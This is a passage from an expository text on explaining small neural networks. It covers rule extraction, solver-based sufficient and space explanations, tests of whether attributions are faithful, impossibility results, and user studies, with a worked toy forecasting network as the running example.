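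They then compile the rules into a new network whose structure follows their logic. Each condition outputs 1 if it holds and 0 if it doesn't. Multiplying the outputs of a rule's conditions gives 1 only if they all hold. To combine two rules for the same class, with outputs A and B, the network computes A + B − A·B, which is 1 if either rule applies.

Alsowail and colleagues tried three ways of cutting the number of rules. The first removes rules and measures the change in accuracy. For breast cancer, they removed each rule, pair of rules and triplet in turn, which took 469 runs. The second scores each rule by the importance of its inputs in the decision tree, then checks the choice by removing rules. The third calculates a Shapley value for each rule, treating rules the way SHAP treats inputs.

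| Model | Breast cancer | Diabetes |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 94% | 77% |
| All rules | 89% (14 rules) | 72% (31 rules) |
| Chosen by removal | 92% (11 rules) | 73% (28 rules) |
| Chosen by input importance | 90% (5 rules) | 66% (11 rules) |
| Chosen by Shapley value | 92% (4 rules) | 73% (8 rules) |

A doctor might reasonably prefer four rules with 92% accuracy to the network. But accuracy here measures how often the rules match the correct diagnosis, so it doesn't show whether they explain the network. Alsowail and colleagues define fidelity as the share of cases where the tree and the network give the same answer, but they don't report a value for it.

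The accuracies only loosely limit how often the final rules and the network agree. With two classes, they could agree on 86% to 98% of the breast cancer cases and 50% to 96% of the diabetes cases. Choosing rules by accuracy can even reduce the agreement, because a rule that reproduces one of the network's mistakes lowers the accuracy and may be removed.

Alsowail and colleagues also promise "structural guarantees". These apply to the new network, which can't make a prediction that its rules don't support. They don't carry over to the original network because, as the researchers acknowledge, the tree only approximates it.

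Trees of this kind also can only approximate a boundary that depends on two inputs at once, because each test compares one input with a fixed value. In the example network, when recent use is low and the hour is between 0.5 and 2, the forecast is high exactly when temperature is at least as large as the hour. A tree would have to approximate that diagonal line with a staircase, using smaller steps for a closer fit.

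### Naming a neuron by concept induction

Logic can also describe a single neuron. Concept induction takes two sets of inputs, ones that activate the neuron and ones that don't, and searches for a logical description that fits the first set and not the second. *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods* (2024) uses concept induction to name neurons in an image classifier, drawing on a hierarchy of about 2 million classes derived from Wikipedia.

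In *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning* (2023), each photo comes with a list of the objects in it, and the method connects the photo to the hierarchy by matching each object to the class with the same name, such as "door". If no description separates the two sets perfectly, the search returns approximate ones with accuracy scores.

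*Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction* (2026) uses concept induction to name neurons at three depths and builds its background knowledge from measurements of image patches. According to the paper, earlier studies named only neurons in the last dense layer and relied on object lists for whole images.

For a small network on tabular data, the useful vocabulary would be comparisons between inputs rather than objects. A search limited to statements such as "recent use is above 2" could not describe h3 exactly, but if it could also subtract one input from another, it could find "recent use exceeds the hour by more than 1". Even a description that separates the examples perfectly may fail on other inputs, so concept induction also belongs with the methods that imitate the network.

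### An exact rule and a minimal reason

For a guarantee, we can start from the formula for a linear region. In the example network, it gives this rule:

If x1 > 0, x1 + x2 > 1, x3 − x2 ≤ 1 and x2 < 2, then y = x1 − x2 + 3.

This is still a trace, because the conditions keep every neuron in the state it has at (2, 1, 1).

Often the exact forecast matters less than a decision based on it, such as whether to expect high use. For such decisions, *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (2026) defines an abductive explanation, also known as a minimal sufficient reason. It is a set of the case's input values that, if kept fixed, guarantee that the network gives the same class for all allowed values of the other inputs. Removing any value from the set would break the guarantee.

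At (2, 1, 1), the minimal sufficient reason for "high" is that temperature is 2. To prove this, we can look for an hour and a recent use that would bring the forecast below 3. With temperature at 2, h1 and h2 are always active, which leaves two cases for g1:

- If g1 is active, the hour is below 2 and the forecast is 5 − x2 + h3. It can only be below 3 if the hour is above 2, which is a contradiction.
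- If g1 is inactive, the hour is at least 2 and the forecast is 1 + x2 + h3. It can only be below 3 if the hour is below 2, which is also a contradiction.

Since h3 is never negative, recent use can't help lower the forecast in either case. Temperature is also necessary here, because (0, 1, 1) has the same hour and recent use but a forecast of 2.

The hour isn't part of the reason, although its contribution by gradient times input is −1. That contribution measures how much the hour's value adds to the forecast, but the hour belongs in the reason only if changing it could change the class. The lowest forecast, at an hour of 2, is 3, which still counts as high, so changing the hour can't change the class. If "high" meant at least 4, the reason would need both the temperature of 2 and the hour of 1.

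A sufficient reason doesn't show what lowered the forecast. It also doesn't show which neurons carried the influence, because the same reason covers (2, 1, 1), where g1 is active, and (2, 3, 1), where g1 is inactive.

A case can have several minimal reasons, as *Slice and Explain* (2026) points out. At (2, 4, 1), a temperature of 2 guarantees a high forecast, and so does an hour of 4. Someone who sees only one of these reasons could wrongly conclude that the other input didn't matter.

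### How a solver finds a reason

The usual procedure tries to remove inputs from the reason one at a time. It lets an input vary and uses a solver to search for allowed inputs that change the class. If the solver finds any, the input goes back into the reason. If the solver proves that none exist, the input stays out. The order can affect the result. At (2, 4, 1), the reason is the hour if the procedure tries to remove temperature first, and temperature if it tries the hour first.

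Many of these methods use SMT solvers, programs that search for values satisfying both logical conditions and inequalities. The solver receives the network's formulas, the allowed range of each input, the values held fixed and the requirement that the class change. It represents each ReLU as a choice between two branches, as in the proof above. It chooses branches, checks whether the resulting inequalities have a solution, and goes back to try another branch if they don't. Fifty ReLU neurons have about 10¹⁵ combinations of branches. A solver can rule out many at once, but the search can still be very slow.

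A proof of this kind is only as reliable as its description of the network. Solvers usually work with exact numbers, while networks run with rounded ones. The forecast at (2, 2, 1) is exactly 3, and in a trained network a rounding error could push such a case below the threshold.

### Reasons that relate inputs to each other

*Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (Labbaf, Kolárik and colleagues, 2025) defines a space explanation as any formula about the inputs that guarantees the class. The formula can include a condition such as "temperature is at least as large as the hour", which a sufficient reason can't express because it fixes individual inputs.

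To find one, they use Craig interpolation. This needs two statements that can't both be true. For the example, statement A is "the input is (2, 1, 1)", and statement B combines the network's formulas and the allowed ranges with "the forecast is below 3". An interpolant is a formula that follows from A, contradicts B and contains only variables that appear in both, which here means the inputs. "Temperature is at least 2" meets these requirements. So does this formula:

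x1 ≥ x2, x1 + x2 > 1 and x2 < 2

The solver constructs the interpolant from its proof that A and B conflict, so one search is enough. Different algorithms get different interpolants from the same proof, some covering little more than the original case and others covering far more.

Labbaf and colleagues compared three types of explanation on a network with one hidden layer of 50 neurons that predicts heart attack risk from 13 inputs. The figures are averages per case.

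| Explanation | Inputs no longer fixed | Conditions | Solver calls | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal sufficient reason | 38% | 8.1 | 13 | 0.08 |
| Sufficient reason widened to intervals | 79% | 9.3 | 40.4 | 0.53 |
| Space explanation | 100% | 51.0 | 1 | 0.04 |

Space explanations were the fastest to compute, but their 51 inequalities are much harder to read than eight input values. Removing every unnecessary inequality cut one version from 51 to 3.8 on average, which is short enough to read, but took about 17 seconds per case instead of 0.04. On two other networks, this full reduction didn't finish 50 cases within two hours. One was for obesity levels, with 15 inputs and layers of 10, 20 and 10 neurons, and the other recognised handwritten digits, with 784 inputs and 200 hidden neurons. Without reduction, a space explanation took about 0.3 seconds for the obesity network and 10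 seconds for the digit network.

Freeing every input doesn't make an explanation more general in all respects. Labbaf and colleagues compared their space explanations with the interval explanations and consistently found that neither contained the other. Likewise, neither of the two interpolants for the example network contains the other, because only the first covers (2, 3, 1) and only the second covers (1, 1, 1).

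They also plotted explanations for pairs of inputs, with the other inputs fixed, and remark that some of the relations resemble real-world phenomena, such as a high risk with increasing age and decreasing blood pressure. The link to decreasing blood pressure is surprising, since high blood pressure is a well-known risk factor. A proof that the network behaves this way could help a doctor spot a relation worth questioning, but it doesn't make the relation medically correct.

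### Using activations to guide the search

Labbaf and colleagues' method slows down as networks get deeper because every layer adds more branches. *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (Kolárik, Labbaf and colleagues, 2026) presents two ways to speed it up using the activations for the case being explained.

Guiding a neuron means the solver first tries the branch the neuron takes in that case. If this branch fails, the solver can still try the other, so guiding changes the order of the search but not what counts as a correct explanation.

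Fixing a neuron removes the other branch. The result would then be wrong for inputs that switch the neuron, so the method adds the neuron's condition to the explanation. If we fix every neuron in the example network, the solver only has to handle the formula x1 − x2 + 3, which is at least 3 when x1 ≥ x2. The explanation is then x1 ≥ x2 together with the four conditions for the region.

Kolárik and colleagues use an even simpler example, with three inputs from 0 to 4 and two hidden neurons whose pre-activations are 2·x1 + x3 and x2 − x1 − x3. At (1, 1, 3), these are 5 and −3, so the first neuron is on and the second is off. With both neurons fixed in these states, the score for the first class is 2·x1 + x3 and the score for the second is its negative. The first neuron is on only when 2·x1 + x3 is positive, so the on/off pattern alone guarantees the first class.

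Fixing can exclude inputs unnecessarily. In the running example, the condition x3 − x2 ≤ 1 keeps h3 inactive, but activating h3 could only raise the forecast. Dropping this condition would increase the explanation's coverage from 17% to 36% of all inputs, and the explanation would still be correct.

A hybrid method is meant to limit such losses. It finds a similar input with a different class and fixes only the neurons that stay in the same state for both inputs. This might not help here, because the input (1.4, 1.6, 1) has a forecast of 2.8 and the same active neurons as (2, 1, 1). If the method used that input, it would fix every neuron.

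Kolárik and colleagues tested these options on 100 cases from each of five datasets. The networks had 50 neurons per hidden layer, with up to 8 layers for the two medical datasets and up to 14 for the three image datasets. The solver had 5 minutes per explanation for the medical networks and 10 or 15 minutes for the image networks.

The original method never finished on heart-attack networks with more than four layers. Guiding alone was a large improvement. Fixing every neuron was fastest on the medical data and traffic signs, but it ran out of time on deeper networks for handwritten digits and photos of objects. The hybrid method usually came first or second. VeriX, an established tool that frees inputs one at a time, was slightly faster on the heart-attack data but much slower on images, which have hundreds or thousands of inputs.

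Surprisingly, fixing neurons also produced more general explanations, even though it adds restrictions. On heart-attack networks with one to four layers, every explanation found by guiding alone was contained in the one found by fixing all the neurons. Kolárik and colleagues suggest that the interpolation algorithm generalises more easily from the simpler inequalities that remain. That is plausible, but the advantage would then come from the algorithm, since a solver free to use both branches could in principle find an explanation at least as general, as in the example network. The comparison also used an algorithm whose explanations stay close to the original case. With algorithms whose explanations cover more, the results of the two methods often overlapped without either containing the other.

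The main drawback of these explanations is their size. They can take up tens or hundreds of megabytes, while VeriX's take up a few kilobytes. A traffic-sign network with 14 hidden layers of 50 neurons has about 189,000 weights and biases, which fit into less than one megabyte in the usual format. The explanation of a single prediction can therefore be many times larger than the network.

Kolárik and colleagues reply that other programs can turn such a formula into a picture within seconds. For a handwritten digit, the picture shows a version of the image that has some darker pixels but is still covered by the explanation. It gives a sense of how much the digit could change without affecting the classification, but it is only one of the many images the guarantee covers.

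## Testing whether a trace is faithful

Unlike a solver's explanation, most traces do not come with a proof, so we have to test whether they are faithful. "Faithful" has at least three meanings. It can mean that the trace's credits plus any constant add up to the output, that the trace predicts the effects of interventions (changes someone makes to an input or a neuron), or that its intermediate steps match what the neurons do.

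Ayonrinde and Jaburi similarly distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate values at each layer closely match the model's activations. A list of credits that adds up correctly meets a weaker standard than either, because it reproduces only one number.

### Adding up is not enough

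In *Improved Predictive Performance and Interpretability for Mesomorphic Neural Networks*, Hammer, Thambawita and colleagues (2026) study a kind of network that produces its own explanation. For each case, the network computes one weight per input and a constant. Its prediction is the weighted sum of the inputs plus the constant, so the credits given to the inputs, together with the constant, always add up to the prediction.

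The relation y = x1 + 3·x2 gives 14 at the input (2, 4). The weights 1 and 3 produce this value, but so do 7 and 0. Someone who saw only the second pair would conclude that x2 has no effect, although raising it by 1 raises y by 3. Networks that output such weights as explanations usually have a penalty on the weights' total size, which is meant to keep explanations short. The penalty doesn't solve the problem, since it would favor weights of 0 and 3.5, which total 3.5, over the correct pair, which totals 4.

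Hammer and colleagues found the same failure in a trained network. They generated data from a known relation in which the two inputs had effects of 0.67 and 0.90 at the point they examined. The corresponding effects in the network were −0.005 and 0.009, although its test error was only slightly above the minimum possible given the noise in the data (0.0115 against 0.0100).

The second version added a penalty that applies when a case's weights fail to predict the network's own output at nearby points. Its reported effects were 0.66 and 0.91, and its test error was 0.0118. The two versions were almost equally accurate, and the credits added up exactly in both, but only the second could predict the effect of changing the inputs.

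A trace can correctly predict how changing the inputs affects the output and still misdescribe the computation. Two networks can compute the same function with different hidden neurons, as in the pair to which DeepLIFT gave different credits, and experiments on the inputs alone cannot tell such networks apart.

### The example's credits, tested

The table lists the credits for the forecast of 4 at (2, 1, 1), in the order temperature, hour, recent use. Methods that need a reference use zero. If a credit is the amount an input adds to the forecast, setting that input to 0 should give a forecast of 4 minus the credit.

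| Method | Credits | Rest of the forecast | Predicted outputs with each input set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input, Re3, basic LRP rule | 2, −1, 0 | 3 from biases | 2, 5, 4 |
| LRP with ε = 0.1 | 1.77, −0.80, 0 | 3.03 absorbed | 2.23, 4.80, 4 |
| Integrated gradients, DeepLIFT | 2.67, −0.67, 0 | 2 at the reference | 1.33, 4.67, 4 |
| Shapley values | 2.5, −0.5, 0 | 2 at the reference | 1.5, 4.5, 4 |
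| LRP with γ = 0.25, no biases | 6, −2, 0 | 0 | −2, 6, 4 |
| LRP with γ = 1, no biases | 4, 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 4, 4 |
| LRP, positive-only, no biases | 3.33, 0.67, 0 | 0 | 0.67, 3.33, 4 |
| Absolute shares | 3, 1, 0 | 0 | 1, 3, 4 |
| Oh's method as published | 2, 1, 0 | 1 missing | 2, 3, 4 |
| **The network itself** | | | **2, 5, 4** |

All the methods except Oh's account for the whole forecast, but only the first row predicts all three outputs.

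The last three methods give the hour positive credit, but the test shows that this sign is wrong. The positive-only rule identifies which inputs supplied positive signals, and absolute shares ignore direction, so neither shows that the hour pushed the forecast up.

The Shapley values fail this test for a less serious reason. Setting temperature to 0 while keeping the other inputs fixed measures its effect only in the orders where temperature changes last, but its credit of 2.5 is an average over all orders. Integrated gradients divides up the whole change in the forecast as the inputs go from (0, 0, 0) to (2, 1, 1), so the natural test is to set all three inputs to 0. The forecast is then 2, as the credits imply.

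Gradient times input passes because all of these changes keep the input in the same linear region. It fails for the hour at (2, 3, 1), where integrated gradients and Shapley values at least give the correct direction of the effect. One successful test therefore supports the trace being tested, but is only weak evidence that the method produces faithful traces for other inputs.

The same test works for hidden neurons.

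| Neuron | Relevance (basic LRP rule) | Conductance | Output with the neuron set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| h2 | −2 | −2 | 6 |
| h3 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| g1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| g2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

A credit of 4 for h1 implies that setting h1 to 0 would lower the forecast from 4 to 0, but the forecast falls only to 2. The credit is h1's activation of 2 times a slope of 2, and that slope holds only until h1 drops to 1. At that point g1 switches off, and lowering h1 further doesn't change the forecast. The combined credit of 2 for h1 and h2 is accurate, however, because setting both to 0 lowers the forecast from 4 to 2.

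Conductance also fails this test for g1, because it compares the neuron with its activation at the reference instead of with 0.

### Observation or intervention?

Danish and colleagues object to tests of this kind, and designed Linear Lens to avoid them. Their argument has three steps:

1. An explanation should describe the model as it was when it made the prediction.
2. Perturbing inputs, overwriting activations or changing weights alters the model's "original logic".
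3. An explanation obtained in this way therefore describes a modified model, and users have less reason to trust it.

The first step is reasonable. The second is wrong about inputs, because setting the hour to 0 changes no weights. The same network runs on different numbers, as it does for any new prediction. The second step is right about overwriting a neuron, which does change the network, but the experimenter knows exactly what changed, and all the other neurons keep their formulas.

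The third step does not follow, because a claim about influence is a claim about what would change. If temperature drove the forecast, a different temperature would have given a different forecast. The activations from one forward pass cannot show this, but the weights can, since a weight of 2 means that one more unit of input would add 2 to the sum. Reading a weight therefore amounts to predicting the result of an intervention. Where the trace is exact, as it is inside a linear region, nobody needs to carry out the intervention to know its result.

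Danish and colleagues take a high R² to show that the selected features drive a neuron. An intervention is the obvious way to check this causal claim.

The main problem with interventions is that they can put the network in states that never occur. Setting h2 to 0 gives an output of 6, as its credit predicts. But with a temperature of 2, h2 is at least 1 whatever the hour. The intervention also raises g1 to 3, though no input between 0 and 4 can raise it above 2. In a trained network, the training data would not have shaped how later layers respond to such a combination, so the result could accurately describe the formula but be irrelevant to every real forecast. Changing the inputs can cause the same problem. Setting the temperature to freezing in a row of data from a July afternoon creates a case that the network never had to handle.

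*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) recounts a dispute about whether one method's explanations are faithful. Critics warned that the method's interventions could activate dormant pathways, which the model doesn't normally use, and so misrepresent the mechanism. Defenders replied, among other things, that the explanations still let people predict and control the model. Both sides can be right, because they mean different things by "faithful".

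In a small network, we can check whether an intervention is realistic. Setting h1 to 0 produces first-layer activations of 0, 2 and 0. The input (0, 3, 1) produces the same activations without any intervention, and its forecast is 2. That makes the result for h1 more trustworthy than the result for h2. With a trained network, we can take replacement values from real cases, try several, and discard any that push neurons outside their usual range.

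### Deletion tests, correlations and known answers

Researchers usually want one faithfulness score that covers many predictions. One option is the deletion test, which researchers also use to choose LRP rules. The test removes input features one after another, starting with those the explanation ranks as most relevant. An explanation scores better if the output changes faster as features are removed.

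The test can miss differences between explanations. In the example, gradient times input ranks recent use (0) above the hour (−1), while the positive-only rule ranks the hour (+0.67) above recent use. Both rank temperature first, and removing it lowers the forecast to 2. The forecast then stays at 2 whichever input is removed next, so both explanations get the same results, although they disagree about the direction of the hour's effect.

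A faithfulness correlation compares the credits directly with the effects of removing inputs, either one at a time or in random groups. Each fall in the output is correlated with the total credit of the inputs removed. Removing the example's inputs one at a time lowers the forecast by 2, −1 and 0. The positive-only credits have a correlation of 0.87 with these numbers, even though they give the hour the wrong sign. Correlation ignores scale, so the credits for γ = 0.25 score above 0.99 even though they give temperature three times its actual effect. With so few inputs, comparing the numbers themselves is better.

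A third approach, used by Hammer and colleagues, is to test against synthetic ground truth. A researcher invents a relation, generates data from it, trains a network on the data and checks whether the explanation recovers the relation. However, the network may have learned a different relation, in which case a faithful explanation would fail the test. A low test error makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out, because two functions can have similar values and different slopes. Setting the weights by hand avoids this problem but can make the test too easy, as in the synthetic test of Linear Lens.

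### How far the tests disagree on tabular data

In *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026) applied several scores to the same explanations. They trained three models (logistic regression and two kinds of tree ensemble) on each of 32 classification datasets. They then explained up to five cases per class that all the models got right, and up to five per class that all the models got wrong. They used LIME, Kernel SHAP (a sampling version of SHAP), and feature ablation, which replaces one input at a time with its average and measures the change.

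The researchers sorted the results into ten bands by the models' accuracy. The table gives the range of the band averages for cases that every model classified correctly.

| Score | LIME | Kernel SHAP | Feature ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the effects of perturbing features (higher is better) | −0.08 to 0.28 | 0.28 to 0.57 | 0.81 to 0.94 |
| Deletion test (lower is better) | 0.30 to 0.63 | 0.29 to 0.63 | 0.28 to 0.64 |
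| Change in the explanation after a tiny change to the input (lower is better) | 0.12 to 0.45 | 0.99 to 1.40 | 0.07 to 0.64 |

The three methods differ sharply on the first score but hardly at all on the deletion test, where their averages within a band never differ by more than about 0.04. LIME does worse than Kernel SHAP on the first score but much better on the third.

Feature ablation's lead on the first score is close to circular because, as Pereira and colleagues point out, the method and the score use similar perturbations. Stability isn't evidence of faithfulness either, since an explanation that was the same for every case would be perfectly stable. Noise may also have hurt Kernel SHAP's results, because it used only 200 samples per explanation on datasets that averaged 93 features.

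Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, test whether an explanation is consistent with the model's behaviour, which requires no correct answer for comparison. For example, if an explanation ranks one input above another, shifting the first should move the prediction more than shifting the second by the same amount. They trained 85 models on each of two datasets, house prices with 8 inputs and wine quality with 11, and kept those whose error was within 15% of the best. That left 16 models for house prices and 27 for wine quality, all of them tree ensembles, because no neural network was accurate enough. The table gives the failure rates.

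| Expected behaviour | Houses, SHAP | Houses, LIME | Wine, SHAP | Wine, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The top-ranked input moves the prediction more than the bottom-ranked one | 6% | 6% | 26% | 20% |
| Inputs with almost no credit have no noticeable effect | 33% | 30% | 28% | 26% |
| The effects of the top two inputs are in proportion to their credits | 51% | 33% | 70% | 69% |

The rankings were far better than random, but the sizes of the credits were unreliable. SHAP scored well in a deletion test on the housing models, which Spieker and colleagues take as confirmation that its explanations were faithful. Yet for the same models, the top two credits were out of proportion about half the time.

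They add that a failed test does not necessarily mean the explanation is wrong. This matters a great deal for SHAP because it compares a case with a reference, while these tests shift one input by a fixed amount. An input that SHAP gives no credit can still affect the output when it is shifted, as recent use does in the example network.

The two studies together cover very few neural networks, so their failure rates may not carry over to other networks. The scores disagree partly because of how the tests work, and that part of the disagreement would carry over.

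### Agreement between methods

Many papers support a new method by showing that its rankings resemble those of LIME or SHAP, as Barua and colleagues did for Re3. This is weak evidence, because methods built in similar ways, for example by leaving out the biases, can share a mistake. In the example, the positive-only rule, absolute shares and Oh's published method all rank temperature first, the hour second and recent use last, and all wrongly give the hour a positive credit. Disagreement between methods is equally weak evidence of a mistake, because two correct methods can measure different things.

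Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, measured agreement and faithfulness together. They trained a ReLU network with 32 hidden neurons to tell positive from negative film reviews, using 116 of the features that a separate network had extracted from the activations of GPT-2 Small, an early language model. They then used SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times input to score each feature's contribution. To measure real effects, they boosted each feature inside GPT-2 and recorded the change in how strongly the model's output favored the word "wonderful" over "awful".

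The three methods' rankings correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80, but with the size of the measured effects at only 0.20 to 0.28. Their correlations with the direction of the effects were slightly negative and indistinguishable from zero.

Flaws in the methods don't explain all of this gap, because the credits describe the small network, while the interventions acted on GPT-2, which may use the features differently. Even a perfect explanation of the small network could have done badly on this test. Still, the result shows that methods can agree with one another and provide little information about the effects that the researchers care about.

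Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences so that they knew which features the credits should pick out. When they added a clause expressing an opinion, the credits identified the affected features fairly well, with a score of 0.79 where chance is 0.5. When they deleted the only emotional word in a sentence, the score was 0.52. This is likely because a feature that has become inactive is near its reference value, where these methods give little credit. A trace built on them is therefore poor at showing that the absence of something mattered.

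### What credits alone cannot reveal

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that some of these failures are unavoidable. Their theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if the credits add up to the difference from the reference. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions, one per input, each input's credit depends only on that input's function. SHAP and integrated gradients meet both conditions.

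The idea is easy to see with a single input and a reference of 0. Consider these two functions:

- f(x) = x/2
- f(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 3·ReLU(x − 1)

Both functions are 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 2, so a complete method must give x a credit of 1 in both cases. But at x = 2, the upper function is rising and the lower one is falling. The credit cannot show whether a function is rising or falling there, because it depends on the difference between the function's values at the two points, not on the slope at either.

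The theorem extends this to any number of inputs. For any behaviour near a given input and any credit, some piecewise linear model has both, because it can bend as needed farther from that input. If someone uses the credit to decide between two possible behaviours, such as rising and falling, the guaranteed rates of correct answers in the two cases add up to at most 1, which a coin toss also achieves.

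This is a worst-case result because it requires a method to work for every model in a rich class, and trained networks might be easier cases. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten small ReLU networks on each of five tabular datasets. For 20 test cases, they moved each numerical input up and down by as much as 10% of its range and recorded which direction gave the higher output. SHAP and integrated gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost all the experiments. Though they failed in other cases, plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data. This is expected, since the test used fairly small changes and the gradient measures the effect of very small ones.

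The mistake has practical consequences. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a cancer-trial study that concluded from near-zero Shapley values that certain eligibility rules had no effect on patients' survival. Such values do not support that conclusion.

The theorem limits what someone can learn from the credits alone. Anyone who can also run the model can try the change, as Bilodeau and colleagues recommend. In one of their examples, however, detecting whether small changes to any of ten inputs matter takes about 20,000 runs for a 90% chance of success. In a small ReLU network, the formula for the linear region and its boundaries gives the answer without sampling.

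*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a different impossibility result for very simple functions. If even one group of features is correlated, credits for individual features cannot represent such a function, but credits for groups can. The example network suggests why groups help. Temperature adds 3 to the forecast if it changes before the hour does and 2 if it changes after, but temperature and hour together always add 2.

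### Many explanations for one network

Credits leave out the hidden neurons. Méloux and colleagues tested whether a description of the mechanism, which includes those neurons, settles how a network computes its output. They trained a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons and one output to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1. The network is small enough to search exhaustively.

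They began with circuits, meaning parts of the network that connect inputs to the output. They ran each circuit with the rest of the network removed and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. Then they looked for ways to interpret the neurons in each circuit as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that fit the neurons' activations. They found an average of 536 consistent interpretations per circuit, or more than 45,000 in total.

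The researchers also ran a second search in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms for computing XOR and looking for neurons that could hold the algorithms' intermediate results. To test a match, they changed an intermediate result in the algorithm, made the corresponding change in the network and checked whether the outputs still agreed. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. So even testing by intervening inside the network did not single out one explanation of how it computes XOR.

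As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to about 910,000, even though the search skipped the larger circuits. None of the networks had exactly one interpretation. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number of interpretations, but only up to four gates. In a network that tells handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

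Part of this abundance comes from a weak standard, which counts a circuit as an explanation if it gives the same decision as the full network. The example network's forecast at (2, 1, 1) is high, meaning at least 3. If we keep only h1 and g1, the output is 6, which is also high, so the pair explains the decision by this standard. But g1 has an activation of 3 in that circuit and 1 in the full network, which would count against the circuit under Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition of explanatory faithfulness. They also argue that a network has a single ideal explanation.

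Their standard would probably eliminate many of the circuits, but it is less clear whether it would decide between different interpretations of the same activations. Méloux and colleagues doubt that preferring the simplest explanation would be enough, and ask whether an explanation needs to be unique if it is good for prediction and control. For a small network on tabular data, the arithmetic is clear, but ambiguity arises when someone summarises it by dropping neurons or naming them.

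### Checking an interpretation step by step

Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, set out four requirements, which they call axioms, for an interpretation that claims to describe a network's mechanism. They divide the network into steps, such as layers, and write the interpretation as a program with the same number of steps. One function translates the network's activations into the program's symbols, and another translates the symbols back into activations. The requirements are:

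1. After each step, the program's state matches the network's translated state when both have run from the original input.
2. The same holds when each step of the program starts from the network's own translated state, so that earlier errors don't carry over.
3. Replacing all the network's steps up to a given point with the program's leaves the final output unchanged.
4. Replacing any single step leaves the final output unchanged.

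Each requirement has an error rate, the share of inputs for which it fails. Checking the first two requirements only involves comparing states, so Danish and colleagues' complaint that checking the requirements means modifying the model is true only of the last two.

To apply the first requirement to the example network, suppose we interpret g1 as the amount by which the hour falls short of 2, or 0 if the hour is 2 or more. For inputs spread evenly between 0 and 4, this is exactly right except when h2 is inactive, so the error rate is about 3%. The label "temperature neuron", which absolute shares suggest, would be far less accurate.

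Palumbo and colleagues tested their own interpretation of a small transformer that decides whether a logical formula with five true-or-false variables can be made true. In their interpretation, the first half of the network reads the formula's clauses, and 34 neurons in the second half check different combinations of values for the variables. The network outputs yes if any of these neurons is active enough. The researchers described the neurons in two ways. The simple description lists combinations of values and predicts that the neuron is active if any of them makes the formula true. The other uses a decision tree, which can also represent combinations that make the neuron less active.

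| Description of the neurons | Errors in the neurons' states | Errors in the final output |
|---|---|---|
| Simple list | 30.9% | 0.3% |
| Decision tree | 18.2% | 1.3% |

The simple list predicts the output better but describes the neurons worse, getting the state of the 34 neurons wrong for almost a third of the formulas. Someone who tested only the outputs would have chosen it.

The error rates also depend on how the researchers translate between symbols and activations. They count a neuron as active if its activation is above 0.5, but when translating back to activations, they set active neurons to 2. Without this boost, replacing the steps up to these neurons changed the output for about 25% of formulas with the decision trees and 13% with the simple lists.

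The precision of the comparison between states matters even more. Palumbo and colleagues also checked an earlier interpretation of a network that adds numbers and keeps the remainder after dividing by 113. The interpretation matched the network on every test input when they treated internal states as equal if those states had the same effect on later steps, but on none when they compared one step's values rounded to one decimal place. The looser comparison ignores differences that don't affect the answer, which is often what a reader wants, but they acknowledge that it also weakens the check on what happens inside the network.

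## Whether people can use a trace

A trace can match the network perfectly and still be of no help to the person reading it. The way to find out is to give people a task with a right answer and compare how they do with and without the trace. For a small network, the main tasks are:

- **Predicting what the network will do.** Would the forecast for (2, 1, 1) rise or fall if the hour were later?
- **Finding an error.** Does the network use an input it should ignore, or respond to one in the wrong direction?
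- **Deciding when to rely on the network.** Can someone accept its good forecasts and overrule its bad ones?

People can like an explanation or trust the network without being able to do any of these things. Trust only helps if people trust the network more when it is right than when it is wrong.

A clear but unfaithful trace can be worse than none. Suppose a building manager sees the positive-only LRP trace for (2, 1, 1), which is short and adds up to the forecast but gives the hour the wrong sign. The manager would reasonably conclude that a later hour raises the forecast, but moving the hour from 1 to 2 lowers the forecast to 3. Without the trace, the manager would have known that any answer was a guess. A confusing trace with the same mistake would do less damage, because fewer people would act on it.

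*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews three experiments that found harm of this kind. In one, wrong explanations made people worse at identifying birds, especially if they weren't experts. In another, on architectural styles, people also did worse when they later worked without the AI. Those participants could at least compare the explanation with a picture, but someone reading a trace of a network for tabular data usually has nothing similar to check it against.

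### The Linear Lens user study

Danish and colleagues tested their explanations by asking 400 people how strongly they agreed with nine statements, on a scale from 1 to 5. Three statements were about cognitive load, or mental effort: whether the explanation was inherently complex (intrinsic load), whether its presentation made it harder to understand (extraneous load), and whether it deepened the person's understanding (germane load). Two were about trust and usability, two were about comprehensibility, and two were about actionability, which means whether the explanation was practical and helped with a decision.

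Participants rated three phases of explanation, covering single neurons, whole layers (including the matrix of stars) and paths through the deeper layers. From phase 1 to phase 3, the median rating rose from 3.86 to 4.35 for trust and usability and from 3.63 to 4.31 for actionability. Danish and colleagues conclude that the explanations are clear and actionable and enhance trust.

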